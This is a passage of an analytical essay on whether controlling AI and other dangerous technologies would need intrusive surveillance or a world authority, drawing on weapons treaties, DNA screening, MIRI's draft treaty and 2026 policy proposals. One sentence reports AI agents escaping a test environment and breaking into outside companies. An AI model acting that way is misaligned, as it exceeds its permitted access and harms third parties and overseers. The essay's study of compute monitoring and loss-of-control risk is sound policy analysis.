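Chemicals are harder to guard because some ingredients of chemical weapons are also used in pesticides and ink. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit ordinary commercial plants as well as military ones. They carry out about 240 industrial inspections in a normal year. About 5,000 plants are subject to these inspections, so the average plant can expect a visit about once in twenty years.

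The convention also lets one state demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another, declared or not. In principle this could include a private house, but governments may take account of their own constitutional rules on searches and property when they grant access. The American law implementing the convention requires the owner's consent or a warrant, and a judge must find probable cause to issue a warrant for a challenge inspection. It also lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

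The Chemical Weapons Convention's most famous intrusion into private life came from prosecutors, not inspectors. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, smeared irritant chemicals on the car, letterbox and doorknob of a woman who was having an affair with Bond's husband. The woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the US law that implements the treaty, but in 2014 an independent court, the US Supreme Court, ruled that the law did not cover such a case. A treaty can therefore affect ordinary people through the crimes that governments create to comply with it, even if they never meet a foreign inspector.

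Inspecting factories does little to stop people who make poison in secret. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo built its own sarin plant and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Stopping groups like that is mainly a job for the local police, and countries can leave it to them because a nerve gas attack does not spread from one country to the next.

### DNA made to order

DNA synthesis is a harder test because a germ can spread. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, many of which check who the customer is and compare the order with sequences from dangerous organisms. The chokepoint is a service, and the checks cover every order from every customer, so they happen much more often than nuclear inspectors visit reactors. They reveal what a researcher is working on, which may be commercially valuable, although some screening systems use cryptography so that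 the screener cannot read the order. The checks don't require anyone to enter a home, and they don't affect people who never buy DNA.

Voluntary screening does not cover every DNA supplier. The companies in the main industry consortium, which screen their orders, say they account for about 80 per cent of world capacity. A determined buyer can look for a supplier among the rest, or split an order into pieces that look harmless. In 2017 news came out that Canadian virologists had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from fragments they had bought by mail for roughly $100,000. They were legitimate researchers, but the work showed what a small team could do. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA. Manufacturers can build screening into those machines, but someone has to make sure that owners do not tamper with it. As the machines improve, control has to extend from a few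 dozen companies to thousands of laboratories, and eventually perhaps to private homes.

### Computing clusters and the MIRI draft

The most powerful AI systems have so far depended on a tighter chokepoint than the one for DNA. Training one takes thousands of specialized chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that relies on this chokepoint. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for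 decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. The ban on building it would apply to governments too.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. It bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, requires permission for between 10²² and 10²⁴, and requires no permission for less. Further training of existing models is limited to 10²³ operations. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by the middle of that year developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit.

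Anyone who wants to train a model in the middle band must first report all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, must then approve the run in writing. The inspectors may not remove data, but it could include medical or bank records, so this is one way the scheme affects people who have nothing to do with AI.

The rules for hardware apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Running at half capacity, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a hobbyist could train small models freely but would need a long time to break the ban. Larger clusters must sit in declared facilities. Each state has 120 days to submit a register of its clusters and must update it at least every 90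 days. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. Owners need approval to move chips and may not scrap even broken ones without supervision. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would monitor the facilities continuously, and devices on the chips might allow the coalition to shut the chips down remotely.

Some American industries already accept supervision this intense. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that meat companies may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site. Few people would consider slaughterhouse inspection totalitarian.

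Finding the chips is more intrusive. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of 10,000 or more chips on the first day, because satellites can see the buildings, the substations and the heat. Clusters of 1,000 would take ten days, clusters of 100 would take a hundred days, and the smallest clusters covered by the treaty would take until the second year. They do not expect governments ever to register every chip. For the smaller clusters, governments would rely more on whistleblowers, black-market monitoring and sting operations, which is much closer to detective work on private people than to inspecting a power station. An electricity bill would not reveal sixteen H100s, because they draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly the same as a fast home charger for an electric car.

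The coalition can order a challenge inspection if there is credible evidence of a hidden site, up to 20 times a year in each country. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials may search people and vehicles as they leave. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft article makes no allowance for constitutional limits on searches, though national courts would presumably impose their own. The United States and China must both agree to each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory, which would make the scheme strictest for countries that did not design it.

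### Researchers and what they know

Counting chips is not enough if researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with fewer operations. The draft treaty therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on training a model across many small sites. States must prevent research the coalition classes as prohibited, and may not fund, host, teach or publish it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

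Each government would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in fields close to the restricted research and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do the restricted work or now do something similar. They could also monitor where these people work and place auditors inside some organizations. The interviews and monitoring would apply to people who had broken no law, since their past research was legal when they did it. Nuclear weapons scientists accept similar checks, but they knew about them when they applied for the job.

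How far enforcement would reach depends heavily on how many people the authorities have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Regular interviews with 5,000 specialists would be unpleasant for them but hardly noticeable to the rest of society, whereas a programme that covered everyone with basic technical knowledge would amount to a different kind of government.

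The precedents for controlling ideas are not encouraging. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it came into existence, even if a private citizen thought of it. Courts have never settled whether this "born secret" rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government took the magazine The Progressive to court over an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Until 1996 the United States also treated strong cryptography as a weapon under its export controls. The software spread anyway, and that year a federal court held that source code is a form of speech. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a precedent shows only that a government can adopt a measure, not that the measure will work.

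They also acknowledge that governments could misuse their scheme, particularly the centralized computing, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. Their main answer is that the present course is worse. They argue that a private company will probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight, and that between one and ten people might then control it. For the treaty itself, they suggest control by several states, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

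The comparison is reasonable, but it works only for readers who expect superintelligence to arrive soon if nobody stops it. It also assumes that the owners could control what they had built, and MIRI's greatest fear is that they could not. The safeguards are the least developed part of the proposal. Researchers may ask what the ban covers, but only states can use the dispute procedure. A researcher who objected to the monitoring would have to go to a court at home, and would have nowhere to take the complaint in a country without independent courts.

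### Nuclear treaties or totalitarianism

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also at MIRI, think the worry about government power is exaggerated. In "Isn't this handing too much power to governments?", an answer on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that governments already regulate an enormous number of things and ban some technologies, such as chemical weapons. One more ban, they say, would matter a great deal to the AI industry but very little to everyone else. They note that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism, and they think a ban on AI research and development need not be more invasive for the average person than nuclear controls are. But they say this holds only if the world acts now, because in ten years, if chips and algorithms keep improving, it may be possible to do meaningful AI development on a laptop.

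The writer Brian Chau takes the opposite view in From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*. He was responding to a 2023 paper on regulating advanced AI by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, which describes three problems for regulators. A model may have unexpected abilities, developers cannot easily make it safe once it is in use, and copies spread. Chau argues that the danger the paper describes is just people's freedom to invent things, build on them and share them, so removing the danger means removing that freedom.

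Yet he makes a concession that undermines much of his title. He writes that targeting AI and hardware companies "at least doesn't include normal users", and compares this favourably with proposals to police what AI systems write. He also says the plan would work "if not stopped by legislators, voters, or courts", and a policy they can stop is not totalitarian, though it may be foolish or unconstitutional.

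Chau's better argument is that regulators will go on to capture the companies and use them to censor individuals, as he thinks has already happened with social media. This could happen with computing too. A few monitored data centres would handle an enormous amount of private business, and a government that could inspect them for illegal training might be tempted to look for other things. Technical limits on what inspectors can see would make it harder to misuse a power that the law had defined narrowly.

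Soares and Yudkowsky are largely right that a ban enforced at the level of chips would change little for people who do not work in AI. They are less convincing about research. Machine learning is an ordinary university subject that students practise on their own computers, and a ban on teaching parts of it would affect far more people than nuclear secrecy does. The nuclear comparison is also weak because nuclear controls have failed several times. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. To meet that standard, a ban might need to be much more invasive than the treaties that failed to stop North Korea, or rely more heavily on threats of force against states that refuse.

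### When an ordinary computer is enough

The chokepoint disappears once a dangerous model can be trained on a laptop, as in Soares and Yudkowsky's example. How soon that might happen depends partly on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today, and better algorithms divide the requirement by three every year. It would fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, and 10²⁴, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, after a little over four.

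A threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model is at the low end of current estimates, which *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts at threefold to sixtyfold. At the sixtyfold rate, the same hundredfold fall takes less than 14 months. A single H100 running at half capacity for a year performs about 3 × 10²² operations, so a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would come within reach of one such chip in about seven years at the threefold rate, or two at the sixtyfold rate.

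These dates are rough because the estimates come mostly from past models, and a method that saves a lot of computing in a large data centre may save less on a small machine. One chip may also have too little memory. But even a large error would only move the dates by some years, since each year of progress cuts the computing needed by another factor of three or more.

At that point the authority would have no distinctive building to inspect. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists possible measures that include limits on the sale of personal computers and gaming chips, and perhaps compulsory monitoring of some of them. Barnett and colleagues hope these measures will not be necessary. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers at all, and say that doing so is certainly not morally desirable.

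The same list grades each measure by whether the technology for it is ready. Tracking the location and affiliation of key researchers gets the top grade, monitoring researchers' computers and activities gets the middle one, and hardware that reports a chip's location remotely gets the lowest. So a government in a hurry would find it easier to follow people than to use some of the less intrusive methods, because governments have long known how to follow people.

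If a technology needs no scarce machine or material, the remaining way to prevent its misuse is to identify dangerous people. Bostrom's figure of one person in a million means 8,000 would-be destroyers among 8 billion people. A screening system that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of everybody else would still flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each real destroyer.

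Someone flagged by this system has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being dangerous. Bostrom imagined frightened governments locking people up when that chance was 1 per cent, ten times higher. The system's error rate would have to fall to 0.01 per cent for a flagged person to have even a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous.

A second test with the same error rate would cut the number of innocent people flagged from 8 million to 8,000 if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But the mistakes would probably overlap, because both tests would flag an innocent person with a violent imagination and a shelf of chemistry books. Repeated testing makes things worse. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.1 per cent on any given day, an innocent person can expect one about every 2.7 years.

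Chokepoints protect liberty mainly because they reduce the number of people who must be monitored. A system with a 0.1 per cent error rate would wrongly flag about 8 million people if it monitored the whole world, but only 70 if it monitored the 70,000 people who attend AI conferences. Investigators could interview 70 people carefully, with lawyers present, and apologize to them, but they could not do that for 8 million.

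### Whether delay makes control more intrusive

If chokepoints disappear over time, it may be better to use them early. Barnett, who is also at MIRI, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. He describes 15 developments that would make restraint harder. For example, chips might spread to too many places to track, or developers might learn to train large models across many small clusters. Someone might build a catastrophically dangerous model, or companies might become too influential to regulate. He considers five of these developments almost impossible to reverse and another six difficult.

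Until someone develops a dangerous model, governments can concentrate on large training runs, but afterwards they have to worry about anybody who might have a copy and a small cluster to run it on. Training a leading model can take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The files for the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted.

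Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft treaty lets people go on using existing models because they thought those models did not obviously do enough AI research to make running them dangerous. That may have changed, since by late 2026 AI systems were writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research. A treaty signed now might therefore have to check what people do with existing models as well as what they train.

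Several items on Barnett's list, however, would make an agreement less likely without making it more intrusive. If the United States and China went to war, for example, there would probably be no treaty and no inspectors. If a single home computer were enough to train a dangerous model, Barnett expects that controlling AI through computing power would become infeasible. Governments might then give up, or try to watch everyone and fail.

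Between those extremes, delay makes control more intrusive, so modest oversight now could spare people greater intrusion later. If developers learn to train models across many small clusters, Barnett suggests lowering the cluster size at which monitoring begins, and admits that this would make the search more intrusive. Internet providers might have to look for suspicious patterns in their customers' traffic. If states stop trusting the devices that monitor chips, they may demand to see everything that runs on them. Barnett and colleagues conclude more generally that regulating dangerous AI after people have built it will take much more invasive measures, if it is possible at all.

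That is true if governments will insist on the same level of safety however much liberty people would lose, but they might not. Voters who would accept inspectors in data centres could refuse monitors on their laptops and choose to live with more risk. Early controls would protect these voters from a danger, but not from a police state, because they would never have agreed to one. Waiting can also make some controls less intrusive. Scher and colleagues think it might take two to five years to develop chips that inspectors could monitor reliably from a distance, so that fewer of them would have to visit in person.

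Barnett's proposals for the present are mild. He wants governments to find out where the chips are, keep the supply chain concentrated and pay for research on monitoring. He also suggests selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing over the internet instead. The reader in 2016 held a similar view, that it was better for people not to own dangerous machines than to own them under surveillance. Renting would spare people a search of their homes, but the rental companies would learn more about their customers, and governments could ask the companies for that information.

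Scher and colleagues concede that some algorithmic progress may continue even under an early ban that makes research illegal. If the ban slowed efficiency gains from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would come within reach of a single H100 in about 20 years. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Unless the ban suppressed research almost completely, or people learned to build superintelligence safely in the meantime, inspections could eventually extend from data centres to homes.

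## Who would hold the power: a treaty body, a dominant state or a world government

Someone has to carry out inspections and act when a government turns the inspectors away. The critics' second premise is that strict worldwide control needs an authority no state can refuse. A treaty body, a dominant state or a world government could hold this power, and they differ mostly in what happens after a state refuses.

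A treaty organization sends inspectors and reports what they find, but it has no soldiers. If a state refuses to comply, the organization can only tell its other members, who may complain, impose sanctions, go to war or do nothing. A dominant state or coalition has its own forces and can threaten a country that refuses, which works as long as that country is much weaker.

A world government would rule people directly rather than through their states. In 1787 Alexander Hamilton complained that the American Congress lacked this power, because it could make laws only for the states and not for the people living in them. Under a real government, a member state that refuses to comply is breaking the law. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas defied a federal court by using soldiers to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to escort the students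 in. Americans could still vote out the people who ran the federal government, so an authority that no state can refuse is not always a dictatorship.

### The atomic plan of 1946

The United States once proposed something close to a world authority over a single technology. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, and a group of consultants led by the public official David Lilienthal reported on how to control atomic energy. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the report was mainly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

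The committee thought a ban on the bomb would fail if every country ran its own nuclear industry subject to inspection. In its letter, included in Famous Trials' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, it saw little hope in an agency with "merely police-like powers" over national industries bound only by a promise to comply.

Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* uses uranium mining to illustrate the problem. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine still has to work out what the ore is for. That is unnecessary if only an international agency may own uranium, because any national mine is then a violation.

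The Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all the useful uranium and thorium in the world and keep searching for more. It would also build and run the production plants and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries would still do other research and run the safer reactors, under licence.

This plan banned the bomb for everyone and gave the authority a monopoly on the industry that makes bombs possible. Banning uranium mining would have made violations just as easy to recognize, but the world would have lost nuclear power. Monopoly appeals to people who want to control a dangerous and useful technology because it keeps the benefits and makes cheating obvious, but it also gives one organization control of all the dangerous machinery. The report warned against a monopoly over everything atomic, which would have disrupted so much industry that countries might never have agreed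 to it.

The authority would have had no army. The report's safeguard against a country seizing the plants on its territory was that other countries would notice at once and would have plants of their own. The authority would have spread the plants among countries to keep a strategic balance.

The financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*). He also suggested punishing individuals, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg, according to the text that the Australian foreign minister sent home (Evatt, in *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*). The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment, so the five permanent members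 of the Security Council would have had to give up a protection they had just secured for themselves. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded the speech and then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first outlaw the bomb and destroy the existing ones within three months, and settle the details of control later. Baruch's plan would have let the United States, the only country with bombs, keep them until the control system was working.

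Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which tells the story from the Soviet side, stresses that the authority would have decided by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control, and that the United States held the majority. This was a fair objection. Washington could usually count on winning UN votes in 1946, so an impartial world authority would have looked to Moscow much like an American one. The Americans also had a point, since they could not be expected to destroy their bombs in return for a promise nobody could check.

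Better drafting might not have saved the plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think agreement was possible or even desirable. They were building their own bomb. At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic commission endorsed the main American ideas by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. We Were There's *1946* lists its findings, including international management of the crucial plants and a ban on any veto that would protect a wilful violator. These proposals were never put into effect, and the Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949.

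Abolishing the veto would not have given the authority any power to punish a superpower. The other members could have enforced the rules against a small country with or without Baruch's clause, but "swift and sure punishment" of the Soviet Union would have meant a third world war under any voting rules.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the bombing of Iran

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and which most countries eventually accepted, demands much less of powerful countries. It divides its members into two classes. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons while they negotiate "in good faith" about disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections, in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy.

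A country may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its "supreme interests". North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. If a member cheats, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, where the five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers hold vetoes.

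By the critics' standard, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a very weak control, since any state can refuse it. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. The treaty is not the only reason, because many countries never wanted nuclear weapons and others felt safe under American or Soviet protection.

States sometimes enforce the rules on their own judgment, outside the treaty's procedures. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. The two states acted as a dominant coalition, without Security Council authorization. Israel itself has nuclear weapons and is not a party to the treaty.

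*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on Soares and Yudkowsky's If Anyone Builds It website, argues that the members of a ban on superintelligence may have to use military force against a state that insists on going ahead, even at the risk of war. It treats the American strike on Iran as a precedent, saying that "this method has worked before". Iran is a poor example of success. Within weeks it passed a law suspending cooperation with the inspectors, and though some inspections resumed, they did not last. The strikes wrecked buildings but left the outside world knowing less about what remained.

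Iran also had no nuclear weapon to retaliate with. Nobody has attacked North Korea's nuclear sites since it tested one, and bombing data centres in the United States or China would risk a nuclear war. Force can't make a great power accept a ban, so it can only help enforce one that the great powers already want.

The website makes a better argument, that leaders would not want to build superintelligence if they understood it would kill them, just as North Korea has not used its bombs. A leader who disagreed would hesitate to defy a coalition of world powers that believed their survival was at stake. But Soares and Yudkowsky admit that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The force a ban needs therefore depends on what leaders believe about the risk.

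Others think that only a world government would be enough. The blogger thedavidsj argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that whoever controlled the world's supply of computing power would necessarily have great power over everything else. A reader of the post went further, saying that controlling AI takes a global government able to suppress any opposition and win nuclear wars against larger opponents. That would be true if a large nuclear power refused the controls and the world could not tolerate even one refusal. Nobody has explained how to create such a government without first fighting that kind of war.

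### Halting and approving

How much power an authority needs depends partly on what it has to decide. Carlsmith distinguishes halting further progress ("red-lighting") from approving the next step once it is safe enough ("green-lighting"). Inspectors enforcing a halt only have to notice that somebody is training a forbidden model, but inspectors approving a new model have to judge whether it is safe, and may need the developer's most valuable secrets to do so.

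Within one country, a neutral regulator can keep companies' secrets from one another, but rival states have no neutral party to do this. Carlsmith imagines the United States giving an international body evidence that its AI is safe. If some of the body's staff are Chinese, or might secretly work for China, the United States will assume that its methods leak immediately. If it also suspects China of running a hidden AI project, it will expect the leak to speed up that project and reduce how long the pause can last.

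Carlsmith sees several ways around the secrecy problem, most of which concentrate control of AI. The leading country could share its methods with everyone, which would mean giving up its lead in algorithms. Countries could merge their work into one international project. Or one coalition could restrain its rivals by force and approve only its own systems, which avoids the secrecy problem by excluding the rivals. He worries most about this last option, even if the coalition is democratic. The planners of 1946 faced a similar problem because their authority needed to do its own research on atomic explosives to stop anyone else from using them.

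A simple halt avoids the problem, because nobody has to approve anything. But Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake to plan only for a halt, since delay does harm too. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of waiting would have to reduce the danger from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today. He expects research to reduce it by much more than this each year for some years, though maybe not for decades.

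A long halt also makes any one state's refusal more dangerous, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given capability. At the rate Carlsmith uses, a country with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, but a small country that the coalition could safely ignore in the first year might still be a serious threat by the tenth year.

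He concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips. The coalition would need the states with most of the chips, but it could succeed even if some others refused to join. The premise that no state can be allowed to refuse is much more plausible for a halt lasting decades, which some advocates want. By then there would also be more pressure to let somebody approve new systems.

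### When stopping is in a state's own interest

A state that already wants to stop racing to build superintelligence does not need a world government to make it stop. Carlsmith argues that a state may want to stop if its rival does, contrary to the usual objection that each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In Carlsmith's example, humanity has a 50 per cent chance of extinction if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country should rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and the chance to shape the future may not be worth that.

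*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical model. Two states each choose to race or to pause, with no enforcement. A state scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If someone loses control of superintelligence, both states score −C. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses causes no catastrophe.

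Let L be a state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, and let B be 0.15 divided by σ, a measure of how uncertain the contest is. The state will pause in response to a pause if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × L − 1

and it will pause even if its rival is racing if

C ≥ (0.85 W / 0.15) × (eᴮ − 1) × L − 1.

If the states are evenly matched (L = 0.5), the winner takes everything (W = 1), and σ is 0.1, the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause even if neither trusts the other. Between the two thresholds, each state does what it expects the other to do.

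The thresholds fall to about 0.3 and 3.9 if winning matters less (W = 0.5), and to about 0.8 and 2.2 if the outcome is harder to predict (σ = 0.2, W = 1). If one state is far ahead, it may pause while the weaker state races, because the weaker state has little chance of winning otherwise. This happens when the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning on equal terms, W is 1, σ is 0.1 and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

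These cases require very different amounts of central force. If both states want to pause regardless of what the other does, they need none. If each will pause only if the other does, they need a reliable way to check, which a treaty organization with inspectors could provide. If only the weaker state wants to race, the stronger one could threaten it or pay it to stop, as a dominant state would.

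The hardest case is when both states race. Even then, the formulas imply that each would do better if both paused. That gives them a good reason to want an authority that could hold them to an agreement, which is the best argument for the critics' second premise. But there may be no authority stronger than the two states, so they would have to agree between themselves on penalties large enough to change their incentives.

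The model may make pausing look better than it is. In it, waiting does not itself make either state worse off, and a mutual pause ends with somebody building superintelligence with no risk of disaster. A ban that lasted for decades, or one that ended with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, would be less attractive. The model also includes only two states, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would make a stable pause less likely. They acknowledge that self-interest is necessary for a moratorium but not sufficient, since states may be unable to verify compliance.

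In practice, the key factor is how severe leaders think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing opinion polls, statements by scientists and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The order is weak evidence of a lasting trend, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. That is a reason for some caution about how they read the politics, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

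### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Its co-founder Max Tegmark defended the idea in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI (Shapira, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). Ball replied that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. He argued that under a ban only a specially approved group could do that, which would create a monopoly, perhaps "a global governmental cartel of some kind". Carlsmith raises the same difficulty with approval.

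Tegmark's answer was milder than his institute's statement. He wanted a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, and companies would have to prove to it that their systems were safe enough. This need not create a monopoly, because many companies could apply and the regulator would not build anything itself. Ball doubted that such a regulator would limit itself to catastrophic risks. AI can do so many kinds of work that professions facing competition from it would press the regulator to protect their jobs. That problem is serious, but it is familiar in democracies and far from world dictatorship. An American regulator would also have no authority over China.

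In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than 1,200 people had signed the letter by the day after it was published, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The blogger Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for a way to coordinate later, not a slowdown now. The letter leaves open who would use the tools.

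Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it and later gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He outlines American legislation with risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators inside companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He thinks stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants democratic governments and companies to set the pace together, and the United States to seek an understanding with China while keeping its export controls.

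Within the United States this is ordinary regulation, which Congress could repeal. Abroad it is closer to control by the dominant coalition. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had already called it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Amodei's fear of those governments is reasonable, but China could object, much as Gromyko did, that the country in the lead wants to agree on rules while keeping its advantage.

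Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", which is when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the suspicion that the companies want rules to protect their position and keep out new competitors. Large firms can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones.

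But Sacks's alternative leaves the same companies with even more power. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he calls the alarm "a panic" and leaves safety to the developers. If self-interest makes companies unfit to write the rules, it is hard to see why they should be trusted to work without any. The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is as suspicious of Amodei's interests as Sacks is, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Amodei had compared independent evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf points out that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them.

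So far the White House has mostly trusted AI companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary September agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a bill that would go further by requiring independent audits and giving the government an emergency authority. The government would still have far less power than a world regulator.

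The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither can inspect the other under this arrangement, so it is even weaker than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI's proposal comes closest to an authority nobody can refuse, because Scher and colleagues want an American and Chinese coalition to lead it, and few countries could stand up to that coalition. The United States and China could still refuse, and their coalition might look a lot like a world government to everybody else.

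Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests a more modest arrangement in which the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in how much AI research AI does by itself, and on which kinds of development would slow or stop if those signs appeared. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be risky and expensive enough that both sides prefer to comply.

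Wagman used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets rules against money laundering. The task force has no police and no founding treaty. It publishes lists of countries with poor controls, and banks elsewhere become wary of doing business with those countries. Many governments have changed their laws to get off a list. But North Korea has been on the blacklist for more than a decade and has neither changed its financial practices nor given up its nuclear weapons.

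## Whether the governed could authorise, check and remove the authority

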